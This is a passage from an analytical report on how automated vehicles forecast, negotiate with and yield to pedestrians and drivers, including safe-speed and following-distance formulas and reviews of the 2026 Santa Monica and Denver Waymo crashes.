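The planner then weighs the probabilities against the harm. Suppose the network gives a 3 per cent chance that the courier behind the double-parked van steps into the road, where a passing car would hit him. If the planner assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 60 to waiting, passing has an expected penalty of 300, so the car waits. At 0.3 per cent the expected penalty is 30, so the car goes. Nobody could tell which probability was right by watching one courier, so engineers have to check over thousands of cases whether about three in 1,000 of the people given a 0.3 per cent chance did step out. A common score for forecasts measures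 only how far the closest predicted path was from the actual one, so a network can score well even if its probabilities are poor.

Forecasting each person's path separately can also miss what happens when two paths meet. Cruise's software, for instance, did not allow for a collision between the pedestrian and the Nissan. Some newer networks forecast combinations of paths. Ten road users with six possible paths each have about 60 million combinations, so these networks keep only a few of the most likely. Forecasting also depends on the software keeping track of each person, which Uber's test car failed to do before it killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

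### Reading people's intentions

A driver sees much more than positions and speeds. Wann, the psychologist who reviewed how people steer, describes a child who has moved to the edge of the pavement. An attentive driver carries on if the child is holding a parent's hand, but gets ready to brake if the child's hands are free, one leg is moving and the parent is on the phone. An adult deserves the same caution if they walk towards the kerb talking through earbuds and staring at a screen, or if they sway at the edge and look around without seeming to notice any car. Cyclists often look over their shoulder before moving out, because a hand signal would take one hand off the brakes. A considerate driver who sees that glance slows down without waiting for a signal.

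Wann thinks automated cars need a "theory of road users" that would let them draw such conclusions. He doubts that fixed cameras can supply the necessary detail. A human driver can spend about a fifth of a second looking directly at something unclear and then move on, so she can clear up several uncertainties within a second. In 2024 he wrote that he would not be happy to have an automated car following him while he cycled.

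His argument is more favourable to machines than this suggests. He thinks drivers go by other people's surface behaviour, without any insight into their thoughts, and he allows that a simple set of assumptions about that behaviour may be enough. If he is right, a network could learn to read intentions from recordings, provided it receives the cues. Software that reduces a pedestrian to a moving box discards the glance and the free hand before it starts forecasting. Developers can instead give the network the camera images, or estimates of where the person's head and limbs are.

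Cameras also compare better with eyes than Wann suggests. A driver looks at one thing at a time, while a ring of cameras records both pavements at once, though usually with less detail at a distance. Human skill is also a difficult standard to use, because Wann notes that there is little research on how drivers judge one another's intentions and that they sometimes judge wrongly.

### People the sensors cannot see

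Posture and gaze are no help when a parked vehicle hides the person. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes two simulated collisions with vehicles that crossed the Waymo car's path after something had blocked the view. In one, the software slowed the car by 23 miles an hour and began to swerve. In the other, it had too little time to slow the car much.

A planner can allow for hidden people by treating the edge of every blocked area as a place where someone might appear. Suppose that a child could run out at speed u and would have to cover a clearance of y metres between the parked vehicles and the car's path. The child then enters the path y/u seconds after becoming visible. If the car takes ρ seconds to start braking and then slows at a rate a, it can always stop before reaching a child who gets into its path ahead of it as long as its speed v satisfies

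v ≤ 2a(y/u − ρ)

If a child runs at 3 metres a second and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds (invented but plausible values), a clearance of 1.5 metres limits the car to about 6 miles an hour, and a clearance of 3 metres limits it to about 22. Moving over can improve safety as much as slowing down. But city streets often have no room for it, and a car that passed every parked vehicle at 6 miles an hour would hold up everyone behind it.

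Quick reactions cannot prevent a collision if the car has too little room to brake. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests learned driving models by placing an object in the path of a car in a recorded scene. When the object appeared half a second ahead, even braking at 8 metres per second squared could not have prevented the collision in 22 per cent of cases in one collection of scenes and 28 per cent in the other. When it appeared further ahead, braking could have prevented every collision. These percentages would be the same for any driving model, because they describe the scenes.

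### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A driver who prepared for the worst from everyone could not drive at all, so people make reasonable assumptions about how badly others will behave. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), all at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, put those assumptions into numbers in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

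The simplest case is one car following another. The rear car must keep a gap of at least

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max,accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max,accel)² / (2·a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2·a_max,brake)

or zero if the sum is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| d_min | smallest safe gap between the rear car's front and the front car's back | to be calculated |
| v_r | speed of the rear car | 13 m/s |
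| v_f | speed of the front car | 13 m/s |
| ρ | response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a_max,accel | hardest the rear car might accelerate before it responds | 2 m/s² |
| a_min,brake | least braking the rear car must apply once it responds | 5 m/s² |
| a_max,brake | hardest braking the rear car assumes of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, pessimistically assuming that it is speeding up. The third is the distance it then needs to stop. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels while braking. With the illustrative values in the table, the gap is about 16 metres. A response time of 1.5 seconds, closer to a human driver's, would raise it to about 37 metres.

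When the gap falls below d_min, the situation counts as dangerous, and the rear car must brake by at least a_min,brake once its response time has passed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which does this never hits the one in front. The gap must become dangerous before it can reach zero, and the formula ensures that there is still just enough room to stop when it does. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used proof-checking software to confirm the result for cars driving one behind another.

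The proof holds only while the front car stays within the assumptions. If that car hits a fallen tree and stops abruptly, it slows much faster than the assumed 8 metres per second squared, and the car behind may hit it. The rear car could avoid this by leaving enough room to stop even if the front car stopped instantly, but in the example the gap would then grow to about 26 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the assumed values, and they accept different values for machines and humans, and for wet or icy roads.

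The full model covers sideways movement, oncoming cars, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. It builds on five everyday rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, give right of way and do not insist on your own, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. A similar idea has been useful in forecasting. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes methods that calculate every place another road user could reach in the next second or two, but leave out behaviour that would make a crash entirely that person's fault.

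RSS is meant to ensure only that a car does not cause a crash, not that nobody gets hurt. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. What a car should assume about children hidden from view also depends on this. If regulators think it reasonable to assume that a child might run out from behind any parked car, traffic slows to a crawl, but if they don't, a car can run over a child without breaking the RSS rules. A sensible assumption would vary with the place and time, and should be most cautious outside a school just before lessons start.

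### The Santa Monica crash of January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The empty car then turned left onto 24th Street and headed north. Five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign in the southbound lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, on the side away from the approaching Waymo car. She went round the front of the vehicle and crossed the road quickly, passing behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles an hour when it braked, but it struck her near its right headlight.

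This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. The girl fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A Waymo remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911. Police told the Santa Monica Daily Press that she had crossed away from an available crosswalk and the crossing guard on duty.

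The car hit her where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-an-hour school zone. A car at 17 miles an hour covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The car was well below the 25-mile-an-hour limit, but the findings do not include its speed inside the school zone. They also do not show whether 17 miles an hour was a deliberate precaution or just the speed the car had reached after its turn.

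Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the company's software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 miles an hour before the car hit her. It adds that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. Waymo presented the difference as a demonstration of its system's safety benefit.

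### The attentive driver in Waymo's model

Waymo did not name the model, but the description fits one that its engineers call NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a driver who is sober, rested and already looking at the danger. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), all at Waymo, explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* how the company uses it. Before a new version of the software drives without a human, engineers run it through simulated emergencies caused by someone else, such as a driver running a red light. The software must do at least as well as NIEON overall in each group of similar emergencies, but not necessarily in every emergency.

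The model has two parts. One estimates how long an attentive person takes to respond, and Waymo's researchers fitted it to recordings of real drivers in ordinary traffic. The other determines the person's response by trying braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeping whichever turns out best. The model driver is therefore better than a real one, who has to choose without knowing the outcome.

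Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that nobody drives at this level all the time, because every driver looks away now and then. They defend the benchmark partly with a test on reconstructed fatal crashes. When NIEON replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, it removed 84 per cent of the risk of serious injury. They also acknowledge that they made simplifying assumptions and that applying the model to some scenarios takes expert judgment.

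NIEON is a demanding test of reactions, but it leaves out everything the driver did before the emergency began. The 14-mile-an-hour figure is for a human in "this same situation", which presumably means driving past the queue at 17 miles an hour. If the Waymo car had been doing 25, the model human would have been doing 25 too, and the comparison might still have favoured the machine. A more careful driver might have passed the school more slowly, but the model doesn't account for that.

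Much of the research on such benchmarks also has ties to Waymo. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), another attempt to model how drivers avoid crashes, had four authors employed by Waymo, and the company funded part of the work at Delft University of Technology. Outsiders need the inputs for a given crash to check the models, though these ties are no reason to think the models are wrong.

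### Reacting quickly and slowing down early

The published speeds allow a rough check of how much an earlier slowdown would have mattered. The distance a car needs to brake from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between the squares of those speeds. In slowing from 17 miles an hour to 6, the Waymo car used a distance proportional to

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

Stopping from 15 miles an hour takes a distance proportional to 15² = 225. That is less than 253, so a car going 15 would have stopped before reaching her.

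This assumes that both cars brake equally hard and after the same delay, and that the girl comes into view at the same distance from each. A longer delay favours the slower car, because it covers less ground before its brakes come on. The result holds for any contact speed below 8 miles an hour. But if the cars brake at 7 metres per second squared, the slower one stops only about 40 centimetres short of the girl, plus roughly 90 centimetres for each second of delay. If she had appeared two metres closer, it would probably have hit her too.

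The same method shows that only a small difference in reaction time separates Waymo's two figures. A driver who slows from 17 to 14 miles an hour uses a distance proportional to 93 instead of 253. If both brake equally hard, the driver starts braking about 2.3 metres, or 0.3 seconds, later than the machine. An advantage that small is plausible, since automated systems can respond faster than people.

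But a driver with ordinary reactions could have made up for those three tenths of a second by driving more slowly. If the human in Waymo's comparison needed a full second to start braking, then on the same assumptions she would have stopped in time from just under 14 miles an hour. A fast reaction reduced what might have been a 14-mile-an-hour collision to one at under 6, but slowing by about 3 miles an hour beforehand would have prevented it, even with human reflexes.

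The lower speed is easy to recommend in hindsight. Cars pass queues every day without a child running out, and a planner that always slowed for that possibility would bring back the 6-mile-an-hour crawl. But this car had reasons for more than usual caution, because it had just stopped outside a school at drop-off time and was passing vehicles that children might be leaving. The girl's movements were hidden until she emerged, but it was foreseeable that some child might. Drivers anticipate this when they ease off the accelerator near a school gate. The crash gives no evidence that Waymo's software anticipates better than they do, though it gives some evidence, all from Waymo, that the software reacts better once a child is in view.

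Timing makes it less certain what would have happened otherwise. The girl was crossing from the car's left and had passed most of its width when it hit her. The car might have missed her even without stopping if it had arrived a moment later, or hit her squarely if it had arrived a little sooner.

### Criticism and the federal investigations

The Robot Report, a trade publication, objected that Waymo's 14-mile-an-hour claim was hard to verify because the company had not released a video of the crash. Checking the claim requires the distance at which the girl became visible, her speed, and the response time Waymo gave its model driver. Without these figures, an outsider can calculate that the claim is possible but not that it is right. A writer for The Autopian, a car website, read the official description and thought a human would probably have hit the girl too, which agrees with Waymo's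 conclusion but is based on less information.

Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reported local calls to suspend the service, while some street-safety campaigners took Waymo's side. According to KQED, federal records showed that this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that school districts in Austin and Atlanta had already asked Waymo to stop running during drop-off and pick-up hours, after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

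Waymo responded publicly to the concern by saying the crash showed the value of its safety systems. It said it had voluntarily contacted NHTSA, the federal regulator, on the day of the crash and would cooperate with the investigation.

NHTSA opened its inquiry, numbered PE26001, on 28 January. In the opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. This question is broader than the one NIEON is used to answer, and closer to the British legal standard of a careful and competent driver. The inquiry also covers compliance with posted speed limits and the company's response after the impact. NHTSA says the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB's video evidence shows vehicles queuing at a stop sign. The difference matters for prediction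 because a queue at a stop sign could start moving at any moment, while a double-parked car outside a school suggests that somebody is getting in or out.

The regulator later asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones, how they detect children and groups of children, and what paths the software had predicted for the people nearby. The answers could show whether the system had allowed for a hidden child, but the spaces for them are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

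Neither agency had announced a conclusion by the latest available accounts. The NTSB's preliminary findings of 3 March described every aspect of the crash as still under investigation. The agency intends to issue safety recommendations once it has determined the probable cause. The NHTSA inquiry covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times on 9 November, mentioned this inquiry and a new NHTSA review of Waymo's school-bus recall, but gave no outcome for the inquiry.

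## Negotiating with pedestrians and human drivers

Suppose an oncoming driver and an ADS reach the double-parked van at the same moment. She gives way 10 per cent of the time if the ADS stays behind the van, and 70 per cent of the time if it edges out with its indicator on. A planner that makes a single forecast from the car's current position, and uses it to judge every candidate path, will put her chance of giving way at 10 per cent for all of them. It will rule out edging forward as too dangerous and wait, although she would probably have given way if it had edged forward.

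A planner that negotiates has to predict both what people will do and how they would respond to each action the car might take. It then has to choose an action partly for its effect on them. Automated cars influence people whether or not their engineers planned for it, since braking early encourages a pedestrian to cross and keeping speed discourages her. Yet traditional planners often treat the people around the car as moving obstacles, according to a survey by Crosato, Tian and colleagues (2023), *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*.

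### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010) showed in *Unfreezing the robot* that a planner of this kind can fail completely in a crowd. Once the surroundings are complex enough, it rates every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops.

A car 2 metres wide might have to cross a stream of commuters outside a station, with gaps of 3 metres between them. Its planner forecasts each person's position separately, and the uncertainty might grow by half a metre in each direction for every second ahead. The safe gap between two neighbours then shrinks by a metre for each second of the forecast, so beyond one second the car no longer fits. A planner that forecasts five seconds ahead finds no gap anywhere, and it will find none when it forecasts again.

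Better forecasts would not always solve this problem. If the commuters walk 1.5 metres apart, even a perfect forecast of people who ignore the car leaves no room for it. Human drivers get through because people slow down or step aside for a car creeping forward. Trautman and Krause therefore forecast the robot and the people together. Their method gives a low probability to any combination of paths in which two come too close, so it favours combinations in which everybody gives way a little. The robot then follows its own part of the most likely combination.

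Human drivers can also leave a self-driving car stuck. The *New York Times* later reported that in 2009 one of Google's test cars could not get through a four-way stop because its software waited for the other cars to stop completely, and their drivers kept inching forward. By 2011 Google's cars were inching forward too, to show other drivers that they were about to go.

### Planners that expect a response

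Google's engineers had added that behaviour by hand. In 2016 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues at Berkeley proposed a planner that could discover such moves for itself. It chooses

the plan a that maximises R(a, h(a))

where h(a) is what the human driver would do if the car carried out plan a, and R scores the combined result for the car. To work out h(a), Sadigh and colleagues assumed that the human is also maximising a score, which they estimated from examples of human driving. They programmed no signals, but some emerged in simulation. At a junction the car backed up slightly, which led the human to go first. It also pulled in front of another car to make it slow down. When people sat at a driving simulator, they responded largely as the planner intended.

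Pulling in front of someone because a model predicts that she will brake is a gamble on her braking, and she may be looking at her phone. Drivers also differ in how willing they are to make room. Wilko Schwarting and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to measure that willingness in 2019. They described each driver by an angle φ, borrowed from social psychology:

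driver's utility = cos φ × benefit to herself + sin φ × benefit to the other driver

The planner uses an angle to represent how much weight a driver gives to other people's progress relative to her own. At zero degrees she cares only about her own, and at 45 degrees she gives both equal weight. The planner estimates the angle from how she moves, for example whether she closes or opens the gap when somebody signals to merge. Adding the angle reduced errors in forecasting drivers' paths by 25 per cent.

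*Social-aware autonomous vehicle-pedestrian coupled decision-making and behavior planning* (Dang, 2026) describes a more recent planner for encounters with a pedestrian at a junction without traffic lights. Some pedestrians just walk, others consider what the driver is likely to do, and a few consider what the driver expects of them. The planner starts with an estimate of how far ahead the pedestrian thinks and how consistently she acts on that reasoning. It revises the estimate as she moves, and searches through possible sequences of moves by both sides before choosing its own.

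Three of Dang's simulated encounters start with the car approaching at about 21 miles an hour and the pedestrian standing still. In the first, she stays where she is, and the car is still doing 19 miles an hour three seconds later. In the second, she sets off and keeps walking, and the car brakes to about 5 miles an hour within five seconds. In the third, she sets off and then slows, and the car slows only to about 15 miles an hour.

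Dang found that the planner drove safely and more smoothly than people had driven in virtual reality. But the pedestrians in these tests were simulated using the same theory of reasoning that the planner assumes. Real pedestrians may not follow it, so the results show that the planner works if the theory is right.

### The crosswalk game

Even an ADS that modelled people's responses perfectly could be at a disadvantage in negotiating with them. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball argues that a car's safety weakens its negotiating position. He compares crossing the road to chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A pedestrian usually waits, even where she has priority, because she has far more to lose from a collision than a driver does.

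A simplified version of the game shows how much depends on rare events. Let p be the chance that the car yields, g the pedestrian's gain from crossing now, and L her loss if the car hits her. Crossing is worth it when

p·g > (1 − p)·L

or, rearranged, when p is greater than L/(L + g). If being hit is 1,000 times as bad as crossing is good, the threshold is about 99.9 per cent. A driver who yields 99.5 per cent of the time still deters her, because the expected loss of 5g is about five times the expected gain. A car that always yields does not deter her at all. Drivers' bargaining power therefore comes from the few who are drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop, and a safe automated car gives that power up.

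In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary for city planners, Millard-Ball imagined streets in 2050 where pedestrians cross wherever they like and traffic barely moves. He did not regard this as certain. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes two other outcomes from his paper. Authorities might fence in pedestrians and fine them for crossing illegally, or people might keep driving themselves because human drivers would get through town faster.

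For the game to work, pedestrians must know which cars are driverless, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* highlighted. Today's driverless taxis mostly meet this condition, since many carry conspicuous roof sensors. Pedestrians also need an accurate idea of p, which is harder to get. If a pedestrian stepped out in front of ten cars a day, one would fail to yield about every 20 days if p were 99.5 per cent, and about every 200 days if p were 99.95 per cent. It could take her months to tell the difference from her own experience, so she would probably rely on the cars' reputation or on watching others.

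The simplified formula also treats every failure to yield as a collision. But *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) notes that pedestrians sometimes abandon a crossing and retreat to the kerb when the gap looks too small. Human drivers therefore deter pedestrians less than the formula implies. Studies reviewed by Hulse (2022) in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* found that, at crossing points without markings or signals, 60 to 65 per cent of pedestrians do not wait for an approaching human-driven vehicle to pass. If most people already cross in front of or just behind human drivers, safer cars have less room to change how pedestrians behave.

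### Experiments on the crosswalk game

The game can also run over several seconds, with each side watching the other approach. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) analyses a version called Sequential Chicken, in which a car and a pedestrian converge on the same spot and repeatedly choose to go fast or slow. Each becomes more likely to give way as they get closer. But if they can signal only through their positions, the best strategy for both must leave some chance of a collision. A company would struggle to justify to a regulator that its taxis deliberately accept that risk.

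Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried the strategy on a real vehicle, a small one-seater limited to 0.2 metres a second for safety. They asked 27 volunteers to make 20 crossings each, placing one foot in every floor tile to slow their walking about as much as the limit slowed the vehicle. They told the volunteers in printed instructions that the vehicle might let them pass or try to go first.

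Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the conflicts. This figure is a poor measure of who had the advantage, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pushed the results towards an even split. The increase in the chance of giving way as the pedestrian and vehicle approached each other is more informative. The Sequential Chicken model fitted this pattern well between 4 metres and 1 metre from the collision point, but only if pedestrians were assumed to consider a collision as bad as a three-second delay. People would consider a real road crash much worse. Soni and Fox suggest that the volunteers knew the slow vehicle would not hurt them, or were trying to avoid the discomfort of a near miss more than an injury.

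The volunteers who forced the vehicle's three emergency stops said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the person on board who could cut the power, and that they would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. This gives some support to Millard-Ball, because they were more aggressive when they were sure the vehicle would stop.

Hulse's observations in London suggest otherwise. She surveyed 267 people about imagined encounters, then watched 330 pedestrians, joggers and cyclists meet automated shuttle pods in a shared space. Survey respondents did not think pedestrians were less vulnerable around automated vehicles. When a pod crossed their path, people often acted boldly at first, but the boldness faded, and those who met one head-on or from behind usually gave way. Hulse concluded that people were uncertain and uncomfortable around the pods and were not taking undue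 risks.

The London pods were a novelty, and Hulse limits her reassurance to the short term. Residents of Phoenix or San Francisco have had years to learn how driverless taxis behave. But most cars there still have human drivers, so a habit of stepping out without looking would be dangerous. Millard-Ball's forecast for whole cities cannot be tested until driverless cars make up most of the traffic, but researchers could test his claim about individual pedestrians now by comparing how often people step out in front of recognisable driverless taxis and human-driven cars on the same streets.

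### Eye contact and concealed drivers

In 2019, Dina AlAdawy and colleagues at MIT found that pedestrians had usually started to cross before the car was close enough for eye contact. In typical light, more than 90 per cent of people could not tell where a driver was looking from 15 metres away, and could not see the driver at all from 30 metres. Yet most people believe that they rely on eye contact, and critics of driverless cars often say that pedestrians need it.

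In the research Hulse reviewed, only 3 to 4 per cent of pedestrians tried to communicate with drivers through gestures or other signals. But in a station car park in Leeds, where cars moved slowly and nobody had clear priority, people used hand gestures in 17 per cent of encounters. The lack of a human driver may therefore matter little on an ordinary street but more in car parks and pick-up areas, where driverless taxis spend a lot of time.

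*A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) mentions a trial in which the driver wore a costume that looked like a car seat. Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford ran the trial in 2016 and recorded 67 people encountering the apparently empty car at a crosswalk and a roundabout. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver but managed the encounter smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. The trial shows that pedestrians can manage without seeing a driver, but a skilled human was still choosing when to brake, so it does not show that they can manage without a driver's judgment.

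The car's movement seems to matter most. Crosato and colleagues report that pedestrians felt comfortable and set off promptly when a car slowed early and gently, whereas harsh braking made them back away. A car that crept towards them while yielding could confuse them. Stopping further from the crosswalk also makes the intention to yield clearer, according to *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model*. Any ADS can give these cues, but nothing leads a planner to give them if it accounts only for safety and delay. It might brake late because it can still stop in time, which would be safe but leave the pedestrian unsure.

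### Lights, displays and sounds

Engineers have tried to replace the missing driver's signals with light strips, screens, projected crosswalks and robotic eyes. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 620 publications on such displays and found that researchers still disagree about whether cars need them. Supporters argue that a display can clarify what the car is doing when its movement is ambiguous, and can communicate things a driver cannot, such as that the car is driving itself. Critics reply that pedestrians already judge by movement, and that another signal competes for their attention and they may trust it too much.

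Virtual-reality studies tend to find clear benefits, while trials with physical prototypes give more mixed results. The favourable findings deserve somewhat less weight, because participants in a headset have little else to look at and know that no car can hit them.

Researchers agree more about what a signal should convey. Participants sometimes prefer a direct instruction such as "cross", but most reviews recommend that the car show its own state or intention. An instruction meant for one person may reach another. If a car displays "cross" to a woman at the kerb, a cyclist approaching on its far side might read it too, and the car may not have checked that the next lane is clear for either of them.

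Companies have adopted far fewer external signals than researchers have proposed. Tran and colleagues found no widely used external displays on the cars of Baidu and its Chinese rival Pony.ai, which signal mainly through movement. Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. Waymo's roof dome originally helped riders find their car, and by 2023 it could also show that a pedestrian was crossing or warn cyclists that a door was about to open. None of these lights and displays would settle who goes first when two road users meet at a narrow gap.

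### When yielding goes wrong

Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen looked for failures of negotiation in 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars (University of Copenhagen, 2023). They studied the encounters in detail, often movement by movement, and did not try to produce statistics. The Waymo and Tesla cars sometimes failed to yield to people who expected them to, and failed to go when someone had yielded to them.

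The second failure is easy to miss in a safety record because nobody gets hurt. A car stops for a pedestrian, who also stops and leaves it room to go. Its software still detects a person beside the road, so the car stays where it is. She has to decide whether to accept what looks like an offer to let her cross, and if she starts just as the car does, both stop again. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, argues that road users use movement to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. In his terms, the car failed to recognise the pedestrian's offer and, by staying still, made an unintended one of its own.

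The footage can't show how common these failures were, because people upload videos that are worth watching. A supervised Tesla is also a different system from a driverless Waymo, and both companies have changed their software many times since. The footage does show that a car can drive carefully without making its intentions clear. A car that waits for certainty before every move may never hit anyone but still leave pedestrians and other drivers unsure what it will do.

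People often compensate for a machine that negotiates badly. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in stations and similar places, describes the work bystanders do, such as clearing a path and adjusting their walk to the robot's movement. If pedestrians and drivers do the same for driverless taxis, a smooth trip may depend as much on their judgment as on the car's planning software, and counts of completed rides do not separate the two.

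### Waymo's more assertive driving

In late 2025 people in San Francisco noticed that Waymo's cars were driving more assertively. According to electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), the cars hesitated less, passed obstacles more closely and overtook more quickly. Observers also described illegal U-turns and rolling stops. Waymo confirmed that it had changed the programming. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company wanted the cars to be "confidently assertive". He called the change necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

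Ludwick's explanation supports the general idea that always giving way has drawbacks for an ADS. It does not establish that pedestrians were exploiting the cars, as Millard-Ball predicted they would. A car can hold up a street because people take advantage of it, because its planner finds no safe path, or because it is waiting for someone who does not intend to move. More assertive driving would help in all three situations.

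The pedestrian the Journal interviewed had a fairly mild experience. A Waymo yielded to him at a crosswalk, then surprised him by accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. Many human drivers do the same. It saves almost three seconds compared with waiting for someone walking at 1.4 metres a second to cover the last 4 metres to the far kerb. But the car had still yielded, so in the crosswalk game p, the probability that the car yields, would stay at 100 per cent, and the next pedestrian would have just as much reason to step out.

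A car can influence the negotiation only by acting assertively before the other person has decided what to do, for example by keeping its speed while a pedestrian stands at the kerb. This can be reasonable if the car has priority and can still stop, but it becomes dangerous if the planner relies on her to wait. An ADS can keep a safety margin by moving assertively only while it has room to brake, and yielding if she crosses anyway. People who learned that it always yielded could still exploit this, so the approach gives up some bargaining power for safety.

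Impatient pedestrians make such judgments harder. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model* reports that people who have waited longer accept shorter gaps, although Crosato and colleagues cite considerable evidence that people inclined to wait are more cautious. Both could be true if careful people are more likely to wait but each person becomes less careful as she waits. A planner that infers caution from a long wait might predict that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb just as she loses patience.

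There is little public evidence on whether the change made encounters with Waymo's cars more dangerous. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised a CNN investigation that described close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, but judging the new driving style requires comparing the rate of close calls before and after the change.

### The Denver crash of August 2026

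Greater caution can cause trouble with drivers who are not part of the negotiation. At about 2:30 p.m. on 27 August 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped on West 8th Avenue at Delaware Street in Denver, where there is no stop sign or marked crosswalk. A vehicle behind it also stopped, and a third driver hit that vehicle and pushed it into the Waymo, according to Westword, a Denver newspaper. Nobody was seriously hurt.

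The two drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, and blamed it for the crash. Waymo said the car was yielding to a pedestrian who was waiting at the kerb and then crossed without incident. One of the drivers told CBS they had not seen anyone crossing. Police cited the driver who started the collision for following too closely and found no indication that the Waymo had caused it.

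These accounts may not conflict. If the pedestrian was still waiting at the kerb when the Waymo braked, the driver behind could have been right that the road was empty. That driver also had a poorer view, with at least one vehicle in the way.

Waymo's car stopped at an unmarked crosswalk for someone who wanted to cross, as Millard-Ball had assumed automated cars would. Colorado law requires drivers to yield at such places, but many human drivers would have kept going, and the drivers behind may have expected the Waymo to do the same. Its brake lights would have shown them that it was slowing, but not why. The second driver stopped in time, which suggests that the Waymo's stop was not impossibly abrupt. But Westword reported no speeds or braking distances, so it is unclear whether the stop was as sudden as the drivers said.

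*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, Understanding AI's review of 78 serious crashes reported over seven months, includes six in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. The following driver is usually at fault in such a collision, but the Waymo can make one less likely by braking earlier and more gently. Earlier braking would also let a pedestrian see sooner that the car was yielding. However, the planner would have to predict that she wanted to cross while she was still standing at the kerb. If she was only waiting for a bus, the car would slow the traffic behind it unnecessarily.

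## Knowing when a traffic rule applies and when to depart from it

Waymo says its car in Denver was yielding to a pedestrian, as Colorado law requires. A driver has to recognise which rule applies, interpret its vaguer words and sometimes decide there is good reason to break it.

Britain's Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and safe. To apply the exception, the driver has to notice that the line is solid and that the van ahead has stopped. She then has to interpret "necessary" and "safe", because the Code doesn't specify how long to wait first or how much clear road she needs. The exception does not cover a tractor moving at 8 miles an hour, so crossing the line to pass one would break the rule even if the road were clear.

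Some rules consist almost entirely of vague words. British drivers commit an offence if they drive "without due care and attention", which means falling below the standard of a competent and careful driver. No statute lists everything such a driver does. A planner cannot apply a standard like this until somebody turns it into quantities, as Mobileye did with its formula for a safe following distance. Human drivers sometimes get numbers too. Since 2022 the Highway Code has advised them to leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist at up to 30 miles an hour. A machine can follow that advice easily, but 1.5 metres may be too little when the cyclist is a wobbling child.

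### The Law Commissions' three questions

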